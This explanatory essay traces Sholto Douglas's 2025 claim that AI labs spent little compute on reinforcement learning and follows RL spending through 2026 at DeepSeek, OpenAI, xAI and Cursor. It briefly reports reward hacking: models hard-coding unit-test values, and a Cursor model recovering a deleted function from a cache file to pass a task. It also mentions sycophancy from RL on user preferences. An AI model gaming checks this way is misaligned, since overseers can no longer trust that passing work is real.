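# Sholto Douglas's 2025 claim that AI labs had spent little compute on reinforcement learning

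## What Douglas said in May 2025

In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher who worked on scaling reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why AI labs had put so little computing power into reinforcement learning compared with the earlier, much larger stage of training. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had included this imbalance as a premise in a question, and Douglas accepted it. Douglas thought the imbalance would be short-lived and that models would improve a great deal as labs put more computing power into reinforcement learning. The other guest was Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic colleague who studied the inner workings of trained models.

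### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but only continues text. All later training is called post-training. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training where the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely.

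When labs first used RL on language models, the reward came from people who compared pairs of answers and picked the one they liked. Douglas told Patel that humans are rather bad at this, partly because they have a bias about length, and that pleasing them does not necessarily make a model better at anything hard. The method that had worked over the previous year was RL with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks, for example, whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a program passes its unit tests. Models can cheat on these checks too, and Douglas mentioned some that worked out what value a unit test checked for and hard-coded it. Still, he thought such checks came much closer to the truth than human taste did.

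Both stages use training compute, which researchers measure in FLOP (arithmetic operations), GPU-hours or dollars. Unlike pretraining, RL also uses compute to generate the model's attempts before they can be graded. Each complete attempt is called a rollout and may be many thousands of tokens long. The RL-to-pretraining ratio is a model's RL compute divided by its pretraining compute. A lab that spent $100 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on RL would have a ratio of 1%.

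A dollar of RL compute is not obviously worth a dollar of pretraining compute, and Bricken explained why. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each token in a vocabulary of, say, 50,000, and the algorithm rewards it according to how much it gave the token that actually came next. Even if that was only 1%, the model gets a small update in the right direction, and this happens at every token. In RL, the only signal may be whether the model won, for example, a game of chess.

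Identifying the next token from 50,000 options can convey up to log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, though the real figure is a good deal lower because most text is fairly predictable. A pass-or-fail grade conveys at most one bit, however long the rollout was. Toby Ord draws the same contrast in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, where he says that pretraining gives a token of information per token, while RL may use thousands or millions of tokens for each signal. Bricken's conclusion was milder. He presumed that pretraining was more efficient but saw no reason why a model couldn't learn new abilities through RL, and he pointed out that one could in principle recast all of next-token prediction as a strange sort of RL.

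Sparse rewards also explain why RL comes after pretraining, since a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. Douglas recalled RL papers from around 2017 in which the learning curves stayed flat for a long time while the system discovered the basic mechanics of its world. Language models mostly skip this flat period and improve sharply early on, because pretraining has already taught them enough to get some tasks right. Douglas thought part of this early jump was the model learning to format its answer properly and to backtrack when a line of reasoning fails, which takes very little training. If he was right, the first gains from RL took unusually little compute, and they are a poor guide to how much later gains will need.

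### Does RL add anything?

The discussion of compute began with Patel asking, sceptically, whether RL was eliciting new capabilities or "just putting the blinders on them". He had in mind a Tsinghua University paper which found that a base model, given enough tries at a question, could answer it as well as a model trained with RL. This suggested that the base model might already have the ability, and that RL might only narrow the range of answers it considered.

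Douglas answered that he was pretty sure the paper was about Llama and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. He didn't know how much compute the researchers had used for RL, but he doubted that it was anywhere near the amount used to train the base models. He said the compute used in training is "a decent proxy" for the amount of new knowledge or capability that the training adds. On this view, a small amount of RL should add only a little, and the paper's result is weak evidence about what a large amount would do.

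Douglas cited games as evidence that a large amount of RL could do more. DeepMind's Go and chess systems had surpassed the best humans using only an RL signal, given one that was clean enough. He argued that nothing in the algorithm stops it from putting new knowledge into a network, so the rest is "a matter of expending enough compute and having the right algorithm".

The game systems show that RL can teach a network things no human taught it, but they are weaker evidence about language models. As Douglas explained later in the conversation, two-player games with no hidden information suit RL extremely well because somebody always wins, so there is always a reward to learn from. Real tasks are harder to specify, and a model can keep failing at one without ever earning a reward.

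The rule of thumb has a different problem, which is that it treats compute as interchangeable between pretraining and RL. Bricken's contrast between the two a minute or two later gives a reason to doubt this. If RL extracts far less information from each unit of compute, a lab could match its pretraining budget and still add much less. Douglas did say "decent", and he may have meant only that tiny interventions have tiny effects. He was also less certain about the underlying question than his answer to Patel suggests. Near the end of the episode, Patel asked for an open problem that a newcomer to AI research might work on. Douglas suggested scaling laws for RL, meaning the relation between RL compute and results. He also suggested the question Patel had started from, which was whether RL lifts a model above its previous pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

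### The space mission

Patel then asked about Anthropic's RL training, "Why aren't you already spending more compute on this?" He recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that the company was only spending $1 million on RL, "or something", and contrasted that with hundreds of millions for the base model.

Douglas replied with an analogy to space travel, in which a crew that sets off today may be overtaken by one that first develops better technology and leaves later in a faster ship. A lab planning a very large RL run faces a similar risk. If its algorithm is wrong or wasteful, most of the money goes on learning things that a better method would have taught the model for less. The lab should therefore make sure that it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to the large run.

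He added that RL tolerates mistakes better than pretraining does. A lab that discovers a mistake halfway through a pretraining run has a serious problem. RL is more iterative, and a lab can keep adding capabilities to the same base model. He said OpenAI had worked this way, releasing its o1 reasoning model and then spending some months increasing RL compute tenfold for o3.

These two arguments do not fit together perfectly. The parable is a case for waiting until the method is good, but if RL is done in instalments and a bad one wastes little compute, a lab risks less by spending early. The best way to reconcile them is probably to treat the small runs as the work on the engine. On this reading, labs found out what a good RL method was by doing RL a step at a time, and they had little reason to pay for a giant run while they were still learning from each small one. Douglas said as much when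 he remarked that people were still figuring out exactly what they wanted RL to do.

A shortage of good training tasks, and of staff to make them, would also hold down RL spending, even at a lab that was sure of its algorithm. Douglas did not offer this explanation himself, but it fits other things he said in the conversation. RL needs tasks with rewards attached, which somebody has to build. When Patel asked whether every skill would require its own training environment, Douglas described a trade-off between using more compute and paying people to break tasks into steps and grade them. He thought companies were then spending far more on compute, and as evidence he compared the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia with that of Scale AI, which sells training data. Elsewhere he described everything in the labs as a best effort under incredible time pressure, with too few people for the work.

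Douglas did not expect the gap to last. He said everyone else was scaling up RL too, "so I basically don't expect that to be true for fairly long".

### What he expected to follow

Douglas returned to RL compute about an hour later, when Patel raised an argument from two earlier guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They had said that past progress needed compute to increase by many orders of magnitude, and that chips, power and the size of the economy would prevent such increases much beyond 2030. If very capable AI had not arrived by then, they argued, the chance of its arriving in any given year would drop. Douglas largely agreed, but said training compute could still rise steeply for the next couple of years. He said RL was going to be "so exciting this year" because labs could dramatically increase the compute they applied to it.

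He used the same reasoning to explain why R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, had come close to o1 in January. At that stage DeepSeek could put about as much compute into RL as any other lab. Douglas expected the American labs' larger stock of compute to widen the gap during 2025 as RL budgets grew. This forecast is more useful than his remark about excitement because it gives a result to expect if RL compute matters as much as he believed.

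His other prediction was that RL would come to generalise broadly. Patel had observed that the models were strong where they had trained heavily and weak elsewhere, and he wondered whether it still made sense to speak of general intelligence. Douglas thought RL was at the stage language models had been at when they were the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the way to get good performance on a task was to fine-tune a model on it. By GPT-4, in 2023, a single model with enough compute and varied enough training data did better across the board than the small specialised models. He expected the same shift in RL as total RL compute expanded, and said it would be "extremely obvious soon".

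Bricken was more cautious, saying that skills from RL were not yet "generalizing incredibly well". Douglas countered with the example of an agent inside Anthropic that investigated other models for hidden bad behaviour. Nobody had used RL to train it for that job, but it did the job well, apparently by combining its knowledge of code, science and language. A single agent is weak evidence, and pretraining may explain much of its success.

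The analogy also leaves out a difference between the two kinds of training. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the training data became more varied largely because a bigger sample of the internet covers more subjects. Increasing RL compute does not by itself make the tasks more varied. A lab could multiply its RL compute a hundredfold and spend all of it on competition mathematics, and the GPT-2 example gives little reason to expect the resulting model to be any better at filling in a tax return. Douglas seems to have recognized this. When asked whether a model would be able to do Patel's taxes by the end of 2026, he repeatedly said it depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train for it.

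Longer tasks also require more compute. Patel asked whether progress would slow once a model had to work for hours before anyone could tell if it had succeeded. Douglas agreed that this was a complication and said that in biology, for example, the time a cell takes to grow sets a limit. For many other tasks, he thought labs could run enough attempts in parallel.

### Who gave which figure

Douglas did not give an RL-to-pretraining ratio in the episode or call the spending "tiny". His only direct comparison of RL compute with base-model compute was a guess about the Tsinghua paper. He accepted Patel's description of the labs and went on to explain it. He was in a position to know whether that description was badly wrong, so his acceptance is some evidence that RL spending was low, but not that the numbers were accurate.

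The numbers come loosely from Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025. Amodei described RL as a new second stage of training, still very early on its scaling curve, and wrote that the amount spent on it was "small for all players". The $1 million figure appears in the next sentence: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Amodei was illustrating how steep the curve was, not reporting what Anthropic or any other company had spent.

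Patel's "hundreds of millions" also appears in Amodei's essay, but there it describes future budgets, with companies working quickly to scale RL spending up to "hundreds of millions and billions". Amodei gave a much lower figure for an actual model, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic said the same of its successor, Sonnet 3.7, in a message that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted that March.

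This affects any percentage calculated from these figures. A million dollars is at most 0.5% of hundreds of millions, but about 3% of $30 million. Neither percentage is a real estimate, because the $1 million figure was not a measurement.

Amodei's broader statement is better evidence, but he had access only to Anthropic's accounts, not to those of "all players". He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that argument is stronger if DeepSeek had caught up only because RL was still cheap. Douglas's remarks about DeepSeek four months later closely follow Amodei's essay, so the two Anthropic statements are hardly independent evidence.

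Buteau's *Lessons from Sholto Douglas* lists many polished sentences in quotation marks and attributes some of them to this episode. One calls reward design "the primary bottleneck for success", but it does not appear in the transcript. The blunt version of the spending claim comes from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 8 June 2025, a few weeks after the podcast. In it, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (not the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel) wrote that labs' spending on RL was generally small, "especially relative to the amount spent on pre-training".

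## How small RL spending was in early 2025

In early 2025 the leading American labs published almost nothing about their RL compute, so the best evidence came from companies that described how they trained their models. In May 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI gathered the available evidence, which was detailed enough to estimate RL compute for three models.

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Pretraining compute of the base model (FLOP) | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
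|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1.5 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | not stated | under 0.01% |

R1 is the most useful of these because it roughly matched o1 and DeepSeek described its RL in some detail. The 20% figure for R1 is also the least favourable to Patel's premise, but it turned out to be much too high.

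### DeepSeek-R1

The estimate came from Ege Erdil, one of the two earlier guests whose argument Patel had put to Douglas. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, he worked out the cost of R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with RL directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3. At each step the model attempts a batch of questions several times over. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question and makes the better attempts more likely. The compute is therefore a long multiplication:

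steps × questions per step × attempts per question × tokens per attempt × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Erdil inferred about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt from DeepSeek's January paper. The paper did not give the batch size, so he used 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and he allowed 8 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and learn from it. Multiplying these figures gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which he estimated cost around $1 million. Pretraining had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $5.3 million. Erdil was least certain about the batch size, which he thought might make his estimate too high by a factor of two.

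DeepSeek published its own figure in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that getting from the base model to R1 cost $294,000. DeepSeek counted 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour, including 101,000 for R1-Zero and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. Erdil had put pretraining at 2.66 million hours, so getting from the base model to R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours, or dollars, as pretraining.

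The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows that Erdil's estimate assumed about 100 times too many rollouts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. That makes 5.3 million rollouts, whereas Erdil's assumptions imply 524 million. Even if the average rollout was 10,000 tokens long, well above the 4,000 Erdil assumed, his formula gives only about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero, or 0.5% of pretraining compute.

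Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero was about forty times too high in FLOP but only five times too high in dollars. The difference comes from utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a training run achieves. Erdil assumed that RL matched pretraining's utilisation of about 23%, but DeepSeek's GPU-hours, with rollouts of 10,000 tokens, imply about 3%.

Low utilisation is normal for RL. In pretraining, a model can process all the tokens of a passage at once, but in a rollout it has to generate them one after another, so the chips are idle much of the time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Denain and Wu (2026), assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. Its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%, without explaining the discrepancy. If pretraining runs at 25% utilisation and RL at 12.5%, RL that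 uses 1% as many FLOP as pretraining costs 2% as much in dollars. If RL runs at 5%, it costs 5% as much. A claim that RL took "1% of the compute" is therefore hard to interpret without a unit.

R1's RL was small in either unit, though nobody outside DeepSeek could have known how small when Douglas spoke. If he was right that DeepSeek could match the American labs' RL compute at that stage, RL was probably an even smaller percentage of pretraining cost at those labs, because DeepSeek's pretraining was unusually cheap. R1's $294,000 is about 1% of the cost of a $30 million base model, a price in line with Amodei's "few tens of millions" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

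### Models that learned from other reasoning models

The Nemotron and Phi-4 figures look like much stronger support for the premise. Nvidia reported using 140,000 H100-hours for Nemotron's RL, about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1. Nemotron's ratio of RL to pretraining compute is much lower than R1's because it descends from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took over ten times as much compute as V3's. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives a ratio of 0.4%, while Denain and Wu's 5–20% would give between 0.06% and 0.25%.

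Microsoft did very little RL on Phi-4-reasoning, running only 90 steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, or about 46,000 rollouts. Epoch AI estimated the compute by assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, a figure it took from the middle of a graph, and multiplying the resulting 460 million tokens by 14 billion parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Both models had impressive benchmark scores, but they also benefited from RL by DeepSeek and OpenAI that neither ratio includes. Before starting their own RL, Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron on data generated by DeepSeek's R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned its model on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. This data contained many worked solutions that R1 and o3-mini had learned to produce through RL. The scores therefore don't show that a lab can make a good reasoning model with almost no RL.

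This kind of copying takes little compute. DeepSeek also used it to make the final R1, fine-tuning V3 on about 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning. Erdil estimated that these came to 6.4 billion tokens, a negligible amount next to the 14.8 trillion in pretraining. He thought the ease of copying might explain why OpenAI kept its models' reasoning secret. The Nemotron and Phi-4 figures are good evidence of how little RL a follower needed, but very weak evidence of how much a frontier lab was using.

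### OpenAI's tenfold increase

Douglas's example of a lab scaling up RL was OpenAI's step from o1 to o3. The evidence is a chart from OpenAI's livestream announcing o3. It plots scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, against training compute. On the chart, the final o3 is at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered.

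Epoch AI argued that the chart's compute axis almost certainly covers RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25%. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had so little training that it could hardly have solved AIME problems. OpenAI would also have had to train a whole series of o1 models on base models that had barely begun pretraining, which would be strange.

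The chart shows how fast RL compute grew but not how large it was. Epoch AI estimated the size by using R1 as a rough stand-in for o1. It concluded that o1, and most likely o3, had used less RL compute than the total compute of the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, though probably not many orders of magnitude less. It based this partly on its view that R1 and Nemotron had both used more than 10²³ FLOP. With DeepSeek's actual settings, R1 probably used less than that, and so did Nemotron if its utilisation was below 20%. OpenAI may therefore have had more room to scale up RL than Epoch AI thought, but this is uncertain because o1 was probably a bigger model than R1 and would have needed more compute for each rollout token.

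The pace of the increase is also uncertain. People usually quote four months, the time between the release of the full version of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. OpenAI had previewed the two models about three months apart, and neither interval is necessarily the time between the training runs. A single increase is also too little evidence to establish a growth rate.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that until about September 2024, before reasoning models, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. It illustrates this with $200 million and $2 million for GPT-4.5, but does not show how it arrived at the hundredfold figure. Since post-training also includes fine-tuning on examples, RL alone would have been below 1% of pretraining compute. The 1% figure is a reasonable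 round number for the starting point, but it is not a measurement of any lab's RL.

OpenAI intended to reverse these proportions. Dan Roberts, a researcher there, described the plan in a talk at a Sequoia Capital event in San Francisco on 2 May (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2025*, 2025), and the video appeared six days later (Sequoia Capital, *9 Years to AGI*, 2025). In the Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI* (2025), Roberts describes a slide on which GPT-4o's compute is all pretraining, o1 adds some RL, o3 adds perhaps a little more, and RL dominates completely in some more distant future. He contrasted this with an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is a cake and RL is the cherry on top. Roberts wanted to keep the cake about the same size but make the cherry big enough to crush it.

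Roberts said the slide was only schematic, so measuring its shapes would not give a real ratio. For instance, it shows no RL for GPT-4o, although SemiAnalysis attributes some of that model's sycophancy to RL on user preferences. The talk is still useful because Roberts, a researcher at a rival of Anthropic, also described RL as a small part of training that his company meant to make the largest.

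Roberts also gave some support to Douglas's explanation for the delay, saying that RL and longer reasoning had forced researchers to rethink what scaling compute meant. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss (its error at guessing the next token) from much smaller runs, so it knew roughly what the full run would deliver. A lab that can't make such a prediction has a good reason to do smaller runs first.

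### How long cheap growth could last

If a lab spends much less compute on RL than on pretraining, it can increase RL many times over before its total compute changes much. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, and the lab keeps pretraining constant while RL grows tenfold every four months.

| Months | RL compute | Total compute | Total compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
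| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10.9 |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, and the second brings RL level with pretraining and roughly doubles the original total. The third multiplies the original total by about 11 and requires something like a new generation of data centres. Early in 2025, another Epoch AI essay predicted that labs would scale their RL budgets "by another few orders of magnitude". In this example, the lab could afford the first two fairly easily, but not the third.

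The exact starting point matters little for the timing. At the same pace, a lab starting at 0.5% reaches parity in about nine months, and one starting at 20% gets there in just under three. Douglas's belief that the imbalance would be short-lived therefore depended much more on whether labs could keep up the pace than on the precise ratio.

Epoch AI expected that RL compute would soon stop growing tenfold every four months. Once RL is a large part of training, its compute can't keep growing much faster than total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. Ryan Greenblatt, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), guessed that total training compute would grow more slowly, perhaps 3.5 times a year.

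Epoch AI thought RL would probably reach this limit by 2026 if it started near R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months. R1's actual RL compute was perhaps a fortieth of what Epoch AI believed, but at that pace the correction delays the date by only five to eight months. The possibility that labs would run short of suitable problems is a stronger objection to the forecast. Epoch AI itself said that writing or generating enough difficult and varied problems might be hard.

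SemiAnalysis cites Alibaba's Qwen3 models as an example of how selective labs had to be. For one stage of RL on these models, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as the model could handle. Finding such questions can take a lot of filtering, with models attempting them repeatedly.

### Compute outside the final run

That filtering also uses compute, as do failed runs and experiments with different rewards, but estimates of RL compute usually leave them out. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure, for example, excludes its earlier experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

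The omission could be very large. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6%, or roughly $500 million, went on the final training runs of released models. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. These percentages combine pretraining with post-training, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the remaining money went on RL.

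Douglas's explanation suggests that a good deal of RL compute may have gone to experiments, since labs still working out the right method would have been running many small ones. Epoch AI similarly noted that developing a reasoning model might take far more compute than the main run if labs had to test many problems and reward models in parallel. Pretraining needs experiments too, so including them would not necessarily raise the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. But the estimates for R1 and the other models only support the narrower claim that labs spent little on RL in their final runs. Epoch AI found no figures for how much developers spent on research, even from the more open ones.

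## How RL spending grew from July 2025 to December 2026

### Grok 4

Two months after the podcast, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released Grok 4 and said it had run RL "at pretraining scale". xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the announcement of 9 July, describes a run on Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. It doesn't give the amount of compute in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

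"At pretraining scale" is vague, since it could mean that RL ran on as many chips as pretraining but for fewer days. The opening slide of the launch presentation was a little clearer. Read literally, it showed that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used equal amounts for pretraining. If that pretraining amount is 100 units, Grok 4 also had 100 units of RL, and Grok 3, with a tenth as much RL, had 10. On these numbers, total training compute rose from 110 units to 200, and Grok 3's RL compute was already about 10% of its pretraining compute when it came out in early 2025. If xAI drew the slide to scale, Patel's premise was too strong for at least one American lab.

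xAI was probably comparing GPU time, since that is what a company with one big cluster has to share out. With RL at half of pretraining's utilisation, equal GPU time would mean a ratio of 50% in FLOP, and at a fifth, 20%.

Accounts of the tenfold increase differ. The Information reported it as a comparison with Grok 3's RL. According to R&D World's account of the launch, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba compared Grok 4's RL with that of any rival model, and Musk said that training as a whole had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ba is very unlikely to have known how much RL rival labs had done, and Musk's version does not fit the slide, where the total less than doubles. The comparison with Grok 3's RL is the most believable, because it matches the written announcement and xAI had the records for both models.

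Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of that was RL, xAI spent roughly $245 million on it and used over 800 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1. In January, Amodei had written that companies were working towards RL budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars, and on this reading xAI reached that level within six months. But Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up, relying largely on company statements that it called vague, so its estimate is not an independent check on the slide.

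The announcement also gives possible reasons why labs had waited. xAI credited new infrastructure and algorithms, which it said made its training six times as compute-efficient, and a "massive data collection effort" that expanded its verifiable tasks from mostly maths and code to many more domains. The efficiency work fits Douglas's space-mission argument, and the data collection suggests that a shortage of tasks had also limited RL.

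### GPT-5

OpenAI seems to have raised the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute partly by choosing a smaller base model. In a September 2025 essay, Epoch AI inferred from outside the company that GPT-5, released in August, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI estimated that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can use these techniques to cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million.

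The ratio in that example rises from 1% to 10% even though post-training spending stays the same. OpenAI presumably did spend more, since Epoch AI thought the company had scaled post-training on the smaller model as far as it could. But the judgement that GPT-5's total was lower than GPT-4.5's barely narrows down how much more. With the same illustrative prices, OpenAI could have spent $2 million (a ratio of 10%) or $170 million (850%) on post-training a $20 million base model and still stayed below GPT-4.5's total. The essay does not give a ratio for GPT-5.

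Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI didn't do a bigger final run. Good post-training data takes time to design and collect. RL on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would also have required more compute for every rollout, including those in the experiments OpenAI would have needed to run first. Meanwhile, OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI probably had enough chips for a bigger run but lacked the time and data to use them well.

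Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, even though its final training run was smaller. It drew on projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

### Sutskever's remark and DeepSeek-V3.2

By November 2025 people were saying that RL had overtaken pretraining in compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, repeated this to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that, "based on what people say on Twitter", labs "spend more compute on RL than on pre-training at this point". The rumour may have been accurate, but Sutskever had left OpenAI by then and did not claim inside knowledge of any lab's budget.

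Sutskever's explanation for the spending is more informative than the rumour. Like Bricken, he said that a model learns relatively little from each long rollout. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect how wasteful RL is. He was reluctant even to call it scaling and thought labs should ask whether they could use their compute more productively. He suggested value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, so the model can get a signal before the attempt ends.

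A week later, on 1 December, DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-V3.2. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, presents the scaling of post-training compute as one of the model's main advances. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a reader's notes on the report, puts this compute at more than 10% of pretraining costs. This is a company figure reported second-hand, and it is a minimum for all post-training, with no separate figure for RL.

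For R1 the comparable figure was about 5%, so DeepSeek had at least doubled it in under a year. If V3.2's pretraining cost about as much as V3's $5.3 million, 10% of it is only $530,000. Half of the estimate for Grok 4 is several hundred times as much, so even if DeepSeek went well above its stated minimum, it probably still spent far less than xAI. Douglas had expected the American labs to pull away in RL compute during 2025, and on this evidence at least one of them did.

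### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, a company known for a coding tool that has since become Grok Build, made the most specific disclosures of early 2026. On 9 February 2026 it released Composer 1.5, a coding model, and attributed the model's better reasoning to "scaling RL over 20x". Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), an agency's guide to the release, adds that Cursor started from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and used more compute on post-training than had been used to pretrain that model. If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL compute must have been at least about 5% of its pretraining compute.

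Cursor was in an unusual position, so its spending doesn't show that RL had overtaken pretraining in general. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the company's approach as further training and RL on top of an open-source base, instead of pretraining its own model. The ratio therefore compares Cursor's RL spending with what another developer spent on pretraining. To reach 100%, a company that starts from a base like DeepSeek-V3 has to spend about $5 million on RL, while a lab that has just pretrained a $200 million model has to spend $200 million. Cursor also wanted a model for one job, whereas a lab with a general-purpose product has many other things to train for and has to pay for the base as well.

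Cursor's case shows that a developer can put twenty times more RL into the same base model and still have a product it wants to ship. That supports Douglas's remark that RL is iterative. Cursor did not have to choose between RL and more pretraining, so its case doesn't show whether RL would be the best use of the next dollar at a lab that could buy either.

In March, Cursor launched Composer 2 without announcing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. After users noticed, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger wrote on X that the company had followed further pretraining with "high-compute RL (a 4x scale-up)". Both were answering questions about the omission,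 so they had reason to stress Cursor's own share of the work.

Cursor had released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi base, by mid-May. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The last column of this table is Cursor's share of the compute divided by the base model's share.

| Model | Base model | Base model's share of compute | Cursor's training relative to the base |
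|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | same as Composer 1 | under 50% | over 100% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 25% | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 15% | about 570% |

The figures for the two Kimi models include other training as well as RL, so they are not RL-to-pretraining ratios. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), before any RL the company continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of mostly code, then extended the length of text the model could handle and fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. The report's account of the training does not divide the compute between this stage and RL. The 85% for Composer 2.5 is therefore an upper limit on RL's share, which could be much lower.

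Composer 2.5's total compute was large for a company like Cursor. In the X post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, elie (2026) estimated that the same budget could have pretrained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025. So even if RL took most of Composer 2.5's compute, it used less than the biggest labs were using for pretraining alone a year earlier.

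Cursor's reports also help answer the objection that labs would run short of suitable problems if RL grew quickly. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company had to keep selecting and creating harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. This turns existing code into new tasks, though some had loopholes. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. The method also depends on having tests to run, so it is much easier to use for software than for tax returns.

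A ratio of RL FLOP to pretraining FLOP understates what agentic RL costs because it leaves out CPUs. Each Composer 2 rollout needed a virtual machine where the model could edit files and run programs. Cursor's system could manage hundreds of thousands of these environments per cluster, and the training job used CPUs in four regions as well as GPUs in three.

### The return to larger base models

Cursor then announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times Composer 2.5's total compute. elie considered a scenario in which half of that compute goes to pretraining. If Composer 2.5 used 100 units of compute, 15 from Kimi's developers and 85 from Cursor, the new model would use 500 units for pretraining and 500 for all later training. Later training would grow almost sixfold, while its ratio to pretraining would fall from about 570% to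 100%.

Something similar can happen at any lab that moves to a larger base model. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so if a lab doubles both, pretraining compute quadruples. The same number of rollouts of the same length takes only twice as much RL compute, because each token passes through twice as many parameters. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute therefore halves, and anyone who uses it to judge how seriously the lab takes RL would conclude that the lab had cut back when it had actually doubled its RL compute.

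There were good reasons to expect larger base models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in pretraining growth to the time it takes to build data centres and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Neither would hold back pretraining permanently. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had more chips and had learned to scale post-training on larger models, though it said a shortage of pretraining data or RL environments might prevent this.

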